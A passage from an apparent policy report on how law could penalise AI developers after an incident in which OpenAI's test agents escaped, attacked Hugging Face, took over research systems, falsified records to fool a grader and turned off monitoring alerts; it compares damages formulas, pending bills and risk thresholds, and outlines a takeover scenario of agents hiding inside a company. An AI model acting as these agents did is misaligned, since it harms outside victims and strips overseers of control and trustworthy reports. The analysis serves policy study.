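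Near-miss damages could be far larger. Under Weil's formula, the award depends on how likely the tests were to cause a catastrophe when OpenAI ran them. If the tests carried a 1 in 10 million chance of a $50 trillion disaster, and OpenAI could expect one successful lawsuit, the punitive part would be $5 million. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $50 billion, and a jury would hear experts defend both probabilities.

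Hanson's formula does not require that estimate. If lawmakers set his multiplier at 2, the formula doubles the damages for each warning sign present. Three of his eight signs clearly apply: the system acted as an agent, could do many kinds of task, and stole from outsiders. With his fixed sum at $1 million, OpenAI would owe $48 million. Three more signs are arguable. OpenAI may have monitored the agents negligently. The agents took over part of its research systems, which looks like a fight for control. They also faked parts of their records, though Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did this to fool the grader rather than people. If all three count, OpenAI would owe $384 million.

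### Whether anyone committed a crime

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988 after its author lost control of it. The obstacle is that the Act requires intent. Prosecutors could prove that Morris meant to access other people's computers, but no court has decided how to find intent when an AI program breaks in on its own, according to law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies a possible gap in British law too, because it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing such a system is an offence.

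Slabe's proposed offence of failing to prevent AI harm would not require intent. If $5 million exceeded the offence's threshold, the verdict would depend on OpenAI's precautions. Prosecutors could cite the warning signs in May, the missing monitors, and OpenAI's finding that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

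OpenAI could answer that it had checked the test environment, that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about, and that nobody can measure a model's full hacking ability with its safeguards switched on. The last point is a fair defence of weaker safeguards, but it doesn't explain the missing monitors, because monitoring the agents would not have reduced their abilities.

### Closing OpenAI, or stopping the tests

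The case gives little support to closing companies over finite harm. OpenAI had not defied a court order, and it announced its role two days after its own alarm went off. The strongest ground for closing OpenAI would be concealment, if California can show that the company deliberately hid most of the 80 incidents.

People who would close a company only over extinction-level risk would consider the small loss at Hugging Face irrelevant. They would ask how much closing OpenAI would reduce the risk of extinction. Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, so closing OpenAI alone would leave other companies running much the same tests.

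The fifteen attorneys general took the remaining position, suspension until the developer shows control. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they ask OpenAI to stop its advanced hacking tests "unless and until" it shows that it can run them "in a controlled and responsible way". They do not explain in the letter what would count as showing this.

The request also addressed only part of the problem. The first unauthorised message appeared on 12 May, during training, so a ban on hacking tests would not have prevented it. If OpenAI stopped the tests but kept training and releasing models, it would also know less about how dangerous they were. OpenAI's own pause addressed more of the problem because it covered training, but the company decided when to resume.

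| Position | Result if Hugging Face lost $5 million | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation | $5 million | A court finds negligence, or extends strict liability to data |
| Compensation, adjusted for hidden incidents | About $15 million | One incident in three leads to liability |
| Hanson's near-miss damages | $48 million to $384 million | Three to six warning signs were present |
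| Weil's near-miss damages, plus compensation | $10 million to $50 billion | The chance of catastrophe was between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000 |
| Failure-to-prevent prosecution | Conviction or acquittal | The loss exceeds the legal threshold |
| Closure | The end of the company | It hid incidents, or closing it removes enough extinction risk |
| Suspension | Delayed research | Someone can judge whether OpenAI has control |

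The largest award in the table is 10,000 times the smallest. If the agents had killed a hundred people, compensation at $10 million a life would be about $1 billion, and adding $50 billion for the near miss would make the total only about 50 times larger. The less harm an accident does, the more the penalty depends on people's beliefs about the catastrophe that could have happened.

### A warning of catastrophe, or bad security

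Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, thinks the danger was very real. Cotra writes in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the best-known cases of AI cheating six months earlier involved single agents that edited a test or looked up an answer. In this attack, more than a thousand agents worked together for days. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and many looked for ways to falsify their records. Compared with the earlier cases, Cotra felt that this one was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

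Cotra fears that another jump of this size would lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which they may be able to do within six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled its work. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they easily could have. If later agents do hide, there may be no second warning and no near miss to sue over.

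California's lawyers reject this view. They dismiss "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and say the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Several readers of Cotra's essay made the same point more bluntly by asking why nobody had unplugged the internet. OpenAI's findings about its monitors and public safeguards fit the lawyers' argument. However, Wijk and colleagues did not check those findings, because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their investigation.

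The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment and say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call such a report independent. But much of the report is embarrassing to OpenAI, so the company probably didn't soften it much.

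Bad security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Some of them recognised that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway, while others refused. OpenAI's staff had wiped an earlier message board in the first days of July, and agents had built a new one by the 8th. That isn't a fair test of good security, since the staff didn't know what they had wiped. California cites a more worrying discovery that OpenAI reported in October: agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

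The record of past incidents can't rule out a small chance that such an incident becomes a catastrophe. If each of 80 similar incidents had a chance p of becoming one, the chance that none did would be (1 − p)^80. That is above 5% for any p below about 3.7%, so 80 harmless incidents are weak evidence against a risk of, say, 1% each. The past incidents also involved today's models, and later ones will be more capable.

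If a court used Weil's formula, the main dispute would be over which precautions the penalty should encourage. Repairing the particular flaws would prevent the same break-in but would do little about a model that hides its behaviour. If the penalty is meant to encourage only those repairs, the link between this accident and a catastrophe is weak, and most of the punitive damages should be imposed for other accidents. Better monitoring, or training agents to stop when a task is impossible, might prevent both this kind of accident and a catastrophe, which would justify a much larger award.

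### Victims that need the developer

Slabe thinks Hugging Face's dependence on the rest of the AI industry made it rational not to sue. That dependence also affected the company's investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records looked like hacking, so it had to use an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI could offer such a victim help that a court could not, including better access to its models and information about what the agents had done.

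Other victims had even less reason to sue. In two of the four accounts on other services, the agents only read information, so suing would probably have cost the owners more than they could win. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into may not have known until Anthropic told them. Some victims may also have settled privately, and Slabe points out that outsiders cannot tell.

Victims who stay silent are a problem for any approach that relies on damages, especially near-miss damages, because the victim is supposed to collect them on behalf of everyone the developer endangered. Larger awards could make up for the silent victims, but they would also give the developer more reason to offer victims a generous private deal.

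A state can sue, as California did, even if no victim is willing to, but it still needs evidence, and the developer holds most of it. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

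## What current laws and bills would do to a company

A developer holds most of the evidence a state would need to sue it, and recent laws make developers disclose some of that evidence before any lawsuit. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, the European Union has a broader one, and members of Congress have proposed several bills. Most of these measures fine companies for breaking rules, and some let officials stop a model. None would dissolve a developer, and most do not distinguish between a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of extinction.

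### The laws already passed

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can sue to collect.

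The figure of 50 deaths determines which dangers a developer has to plan for, but not how large the penalty is. If a model caused a hundred deaths, SB 53 would fine its developer nothing if it had followed every rule, and at most $1 million if it had broken its own plan. Because the developer writes the plan, it can make the promises vague enough to be hard to break. The victims' families would still have to sue under ordinary liability law.

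New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition, brought the definitions close to California's, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

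Illinois has enacted SB 315, which is separate from the OpenAI-backed bill that would limit developers' liability. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of an emerging consensus on this approach. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out its law to affect AI governance worldwide.

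The state laws count only harm from a single incident, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. If a model that advises hospitals killed two patients a week, each through a different mistake, it would kill 104 people in a year without causing a catastrophe in the legal sense. A federal draft from June 2026 left out the single-incident condition, but the resulting bill restored it.

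The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines by large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, not by a number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems of human control.

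Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. The Commission has to justify any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change it. The Act doesn't give victims a claim for damages, so they have to rely on national law. From 9 December 2026, member states must also apply a separate directive that treats software as a product, which victims can rely on too.

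### Fines compared with sales

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025. The table compares the largest penalties with that figure and with the revenue of a hypothetical developer that sells $50 billion a year. It includes two proposals, the federal FRONTIER Act and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

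| Largest penalty | Amount | Sales time, $50 billion developer | Sales time, Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes | 79 seconds |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Future of Life Institute's bill, one ordinary violation | $5 million | 53 minutes | 7 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an order for 90 days | $900 million | 6.6 days | 20 hours |
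| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | 11 days | 11 days |

A company could commit many violations at once, which could raise the totals, but the state penalties would still be too small to matter much to a large developer unless bad publicity or a lawsuit came with them. The EU fine is the only one in the table that grows with the company's size, and even that would not put a profitable developer out of business.

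A fixed daily fine is hardest on smaller companies. The original FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. For a company just above that line, the maximum fine of $10 million a day for defying an order would be more than twice its daily revenue. At the same rate, the fines would take about 480 years to add up to Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion.

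If a model earns $50 million a day, its developer could keep selling it, pay the $10 million penalty and still have $40 million left. The Act would therefore make wilful violations a crime.

### The power to stop a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It defines catastrophe much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

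According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning if the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then take the case to the federal courts in Washington.

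The order can be narrow. The Secretary could stop a model from acting as an agent but let the company keep selling it as a chatbot. The Secretary must also say what would get the order lifted. If the developer went bankrupt and a receiver sold the weights, the order would bind the buyer too, and it would normally cover new models made by modifying the old one. While the order lasts, this largely solves the problem of a dissolved company passing on a dangerous model.

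The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version would leave stronger state laws alone and still let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

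Two other federal proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

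The SAFE draft also includes civil penalties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the draft's protections as a minimum that states could exceed. In it, the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

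Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how the order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

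| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Who has to make the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, original text | The Commerce Secretary suspends it, for up to 90 days at a time | The Secretary, at a hearing after the order |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court blocks it at the Commerce Department's request | The department, before the order |
| MONITOR Act | It withholds approval for release | The developer, when it applies |
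| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary blocks it or orders an emergency halt | The developer must meet federal standards, and the Secretary judges the danger |

The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft differ on who bears the burden of proof when nobody knows whether a model could escape its developer's control. The MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until the developer persuaded an official to allow it, while Anthropic's draft would let it stay in use until the department persuaded a judge to stop it.

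The government's order against Anthropic's models in June gives the company some reason to want a judge involved. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government, and quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears rules being enforced against itself more than the government failing to enforce them against everyone.

The original FRONTIER Act addresses the same worry by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out an improvised order like June's if the government justified it by such a risk. Developers would get a hearing, but a dangerous model would be off while they contested the order.

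Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin thinks this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would change. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also covers the promised revision. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escapes from containment and AI that automates AI research.

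In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*). Without that ability, a developer might be unable to obey an emergency order.

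The government already delays releases without these bills. When OpenAI was about to launch a group of new models, officials asked it to release them first to a few trusted partners, and it agreed. The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July. The Center for American Progress describes this as government approval becoming a formal practice. A company that depends on federal goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse, and it gets no written findings or hearing.

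Any of the federal bills that the current Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Could a stopped model mean a closed company?

An order suspending one model for 90 days would be a setback for Google, but a developer that sells access to a single model and has borrowed heavily to train it might not survive. The original FRONTIER Act allows orders covering all development, release and internal use of a model, and the Secretary can renew them for as long as the danger lasts.

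That would in effect close the company, but the reason would be the danger, and the company could avoid closure by fixing the problem. The order would also leave the developer free to work on a safer model. None of the proposals would take away a company's right to operate after a certain number of deaths or violations. The MONITOR Act would license models, so a company that was refused a license would still exist.

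The original FRONTIER Act lets the government revoke only auditors' licences to do business. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, called an "independent verification organisation", to judge whether they were managing catastrophic risk well enough. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. An auditor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

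But the same auditor would be almost immune from lawsuits. If it carelessly approved a model that then killed thousands of people, their families could win a lawsuit only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since one catastrophe could bankrupt every auditor in the market. It also means the auditor has much less to lose than an insurer would.

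### Making developers pay the victims

The bills that stop models mostly leave compensation to existing law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, written for state legislatures to adopt, focuses on compensation. It would declare developing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. A developer could not defend itself by saying the AI had acted unexpectedly.

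A catastrophe under this bill means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 people substantially injured or ill, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths count together if one developer's models cause them within 12 months, so the 104 patient deaths the hospital model caused in a year would qualify.

Because of the threshold, a careful developer may owe nothing for 99 deaths but $1 billion for 100, at $10 million a life. This gives it a strong reason to prevent the hundredth death, but also to dispute or hide it. Damages keep rising with each death above the threshold, so the developer still has a reason to limit the disaster.

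The bill blocks several ways companies move liability elsewhere. Businesses that only use a model or build products on it are exempt, so a developer couldn't escape liability by licensing its model to a small firm with few assets. It also couldn't use a contract to make that firm pay. A parent company that runs the AI work from day to day counts as a developer, and the wording might also cover a founder who does the same. Passive investors are exempt. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

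State attorneys general could also seek up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the catastrophe involved critical infrastructure. A blackout that killed nobody could therefore lead to a larger fine than a pandemic that killed 10,000 people, although the pandemic would bring far larger damages. The bill doesn't require insurance, so a developer would still pay no more than it had. A developer would also pay nothing for a near miss.

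Three federal proposals would help victims of smaller accidents too:

- The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, meaning people or companies that were not the developer's customers.
- The CLAIM Act, which Trahan put forward as a draft in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat published her own plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day.
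- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Victims could sue over defective designs and missing warnings, and so could state and federal attorneys general. The Act has no minimum number of deaths.

These proposals come closer than the bills with a 50-death threshold to the view that developers should pay for finite harm, since a victim's loss is just as real if nobody else was hurt. But the damages they provide for, like other damages, would do little about uninsurable harm.

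### Why fifty deaths?

Anthropic's draft uses the same threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

This criticism is partly unfair. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary can act when a model puts more than 50 people at risk, even if no one has died. Negligence, criminal and consumer-protection law still apply to deaths below that threshold.

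Defenders of a threshold can say that it reserves emergency powers for emergencies. Without one, a Secretary could suspend a model used by millions after a single fatal mistake, though damages could address the mistake with much less disruption. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Jay Obernolte's office calls the bill a "risk-based framework". The newsletter Policy Gradients considers the bill unusually promising and notes that it would generally leave states in charge of how people deploy and use AI.

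More seriously, the threshold specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. The FRONTIER Act covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, which counts as imminent if it is "present or impending". Suppose experts think a training run has a 1% chance of producing a model that escapes control and kills a million people several years later. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but a developer could argue that a danger several years away is not impending, and the Secretary would have to prove otherwise.

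The bill also counts only some kinds of accident. If a model killed 60 people through bad medical advice, the deaths would not meet the definition unless the model had done one of the listed things, such as evading control. The government could raise the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that bring developers under the Act, but could not lower them. If a dangerous model became much cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

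### Acceptable risk and extinction

The original FRONTIER Act comes closest to defining how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Under it, a developer has done enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. This is the same kind of calculation as the break-even risk for closing a company, with the model's benefits in place of the company's market value.

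Suppose a model is likely to bring society $1 trillion in benefits. If a life is valued at $10 million, those benefits would outweigh up to 100,000 certain deaths, or a risk of human extinction of up to about 1 in 82,000. The test therefore gives extinction more weight than 50 deaths, but only because more people die. It sets no upper limit on the risk, and it lets benefits to customers offset danger to strangers who never agreed to it.

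The result also depends on the auditor, who would estimate the benefits and risks using methods that it had proposed and the government had approved. A developer's expected sales are easier to estimate than the chance that its model will escape control, so the benefits may look more certain than the danger. Anthropic's draft would leave even more to the evaluators, who could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model.

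Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can impose the same 90-day order, backed by a fine of $10 million a day, on any model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whether it might kill 51 people or everyone. People worried about extinction mostly want an order that stops the dangerous work, so the lack of a separate rule for extinction risks matters less than it might seem. But if a company defied the order while endangering everyone, a fine of $10 million a day would be a strange response, and officials would have to rely on criminal charges or physically shutting down its computers.

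The SAFE AI Act draft goes further towards preventing a loss of control. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. CAISI could do this before a model had come close to killing anyone. Hashim and colleagues say it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill comes close to the position that extinction-level risk calls for prohibition rather than payment, though it bans a kind of system rather than closing the companies that want to build it.

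An earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems. Developers that released a system without taking part in the testing would owe at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing and evaluations for existential risk. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the bill's inclusion of even nationalisation as an option for preventing or managing superintelligence.

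Nationalisation is the closest any of these proposals comes to ending a developer's existence as a private company, and the bill would only have officials consider it.

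## How a standard of demonstrated control could be set

A law that requires approval before a company releases an AI model, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would, has to define what earns approval. If the danger is that humans lose control of the system, the developer has to show beforehand that it will stay under control, because nobody could correct a loss of control afterwards. Lawmakers must decide which systems the standard covers, what the developer has to show, how much risk may remain, who has to prove it, what evidence counts, who checks it, and what happens to a developer that fails.

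OpenAI has endorsed the general idea. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put forward two principles. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and could loosen those limits as safety methods improve. The second is that a developer should pass each new threshold of capability only after demonstrating that its safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but a law could not work without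 the details Constantin identifies as missing.

### Which systems, and at what stage

The easiest way to choose which models to cover is by the computing power used to train them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use it only as a first filter, because a regulator can measure it early but it is a poor guide to danger. Miotti would add a second threshold below his worldwide limit on computing power, and a developer whose system exceeded this lower threshold would have to show that the system was safe.

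Limits on computing power also become outdated quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, so a law that requires approval for each model has to define how large a change requires a new approval. Ball would instead regulate the company, including its internal practices and every model it develops.

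The stage at which a company must demonstrate control matters as much as the size. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers requiring approval at three points: before training, before publishing the weights, and before giving customers access. Approval at release would have come too late for OpenAI's agents, which first got online during training. Even with all three requirements, a company could get permission to train a model and then use it only in-house without further approval. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to help build the next ones, out of regulators' sight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers the models the company releases but only some risks from internal use. A standard of control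 would need to cover internal use in full.

### What the developer has to show

The claim that a system is safe is too vague to test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers break it down into specific claims, such as that the model's weights will not leave the company's servers. To demonstrate control, a developer might also have to show that its staff can stop the system at any moment and that the system cannot switch off the software monitoring it.

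No such list will be complete. Miotti points out that people regularly discover new abilities in AI systems long after millions of users have started using those systems. The developer should therefore also have to show that it would notice and stop dangerous behaviour that nobody had predicted.

Developers' own policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which require the company to add safeguards once a model gains a given dangerous ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that these thresholds use ability as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. The thresholds establish when a developer needs safeguards but not how good the safeguards must be. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to make sure risks are "sufficiently minimized", and lets its leadership accept or reject the advice of an internal safety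 group. OpenAI began rewriting that policy in August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the highest threshold for hacking ability.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a limit should be worded so that different evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict on a model. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" fails this test, because one evaluator might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and another might insist on 1 in a million.

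OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Different evaluators could agree on the score, but it measures ability rather than control. Two models could predict text equally well even if one could work for days as an agent and the other only answered questions. OpenAI also says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is much closer to what a law needs.

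A lawmaker also has to choose a baseline for measuring risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises developers' inconsistent use of "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists. A developer could argue that its model adds almost no danger because a rival's is already as dangerous, and the rival could say the same about its next model. Each release would pass while the total danger grew. A standard of control avoids this if it limits all the risk that remains after safeguards.

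### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Other dangerous industries have set numerical levels of acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues give the figures for British nuclear plants and American aircraft. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives those for American reactors and also suggests a limit for AI.

| Activity | What could happen | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American reactor | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
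| British nuclear plant | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| American aircraft | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per hour of flight |
| Advanced AI, as an illustration | Widespread loss of control | 1 in 100,000 |

The limits differ so much partly because they apply to different events. Damage to a reactor core may not kill anyone if the building around it holds. The United States has more than ninety reactors, so it could meet its limit and still have a core damaged about once a century. American regulators therefore have a separate goal that the risk of death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1% of certain other risks that people face.

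The British figures are part of an approach called the tolerability of risk. A plant may not operate if its risk is above the upper limit, and regulators generally leave it alone if the risk is below the lower one. Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means paying for every further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company that pays in full for the harm it causes will spend up to $1 to prevent $1 of expected harm, but ALARP can require more. If a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean ten to one, an operator would have to spend $9 million to prevent $1 million of harm. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues say the rule is vague and holds back innovation.

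These limits can't be applied directly to extinction. If a plant exposes each of its 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in a million risk of death every year, about one will die per century. If an AI developer exposed all 8.2 billion people to the same risk, the expected number of deaths would be 8,200 a year. Many regulators already set separate limits for accidents according to how many people they could kill, and Clymer and colleagues recommend the same for AI, with the lowest limits for the worst outcomes.

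Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000, about half the break-even risk for closing Anthropic, but they don't say what period it covers, and the total risk depends on it. If ten developers each ran that risk every year for a century, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1%. If the limit applied separately to each model and each developer released ten models a year, the chance would be nearly 10%. A legislature would do better to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers.

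A developer could also divide a large danger into many small ones that each meet the standard. American regulators of rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: falling debris, toxic gas and the force of an explosion. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A similar limit for AI would cover the combined risk from every route to a loss of control.

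### A fixed ceiling, or a balance of benefits and risks

The original FRONTIER Act would allow a catastrophic risk if a model's benefits outweighed it, whereas a fixed ceiling would prohibit any risk above a certain size, however useful the model was.

The ceiling can increase expected deaths. Suppose a model would certainly save a million people over the next twenty years but carried a 1 in 50,000 risk of human extinction. That risk amounts to 164,000 expected deaths, so the model would save a net 836,000 lives in expectation, but a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 would forbid it.

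But the developer could often delay the release instead of cancelling it. If a year's extra work would halve the risk, the delay would lead to about 50,000 deaths and prevent 82,000. Officials can also account for this in the balancing test, as long as they compare releasing now with releasing later. If they compare releasing now only with never releasing, the developer has little reason to do the extra work.

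Balancing also gives the most ambitious projects the largest allowance, so a developer would have a strong incentive to make its forecast of the benefits sound impressive.

The British approach combines the two methods. A ceiling rules out the worst risks, and below it the developer still has to weigh the cost of each precaution. With extinction at stake, even very expensive precautions would be justified. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. If each life is valued at $10 million, monitoring that cost a developer $4 billion a year would be worth buying even if it reduced the risk of extinction by only 1 in 20 million.

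Koessler and colleagues would use a numerical risk limit to set capability thresholds, but not yet to decide directly whether a model goes ahead, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. A regulator would first choose an acceptable risk, then map the ways a system could cause the disaster, and work out which abilities would push the risk above the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. The developer would test for those abilities, which is easier than estimating the risk itself. Choosing the limit in advance would also stop a company from deciding after the tests that whatever it found was acceptable. The threshold would still depend on how well the regulator had mapped the ways a system could cause the disaster.

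### Who has to prove it

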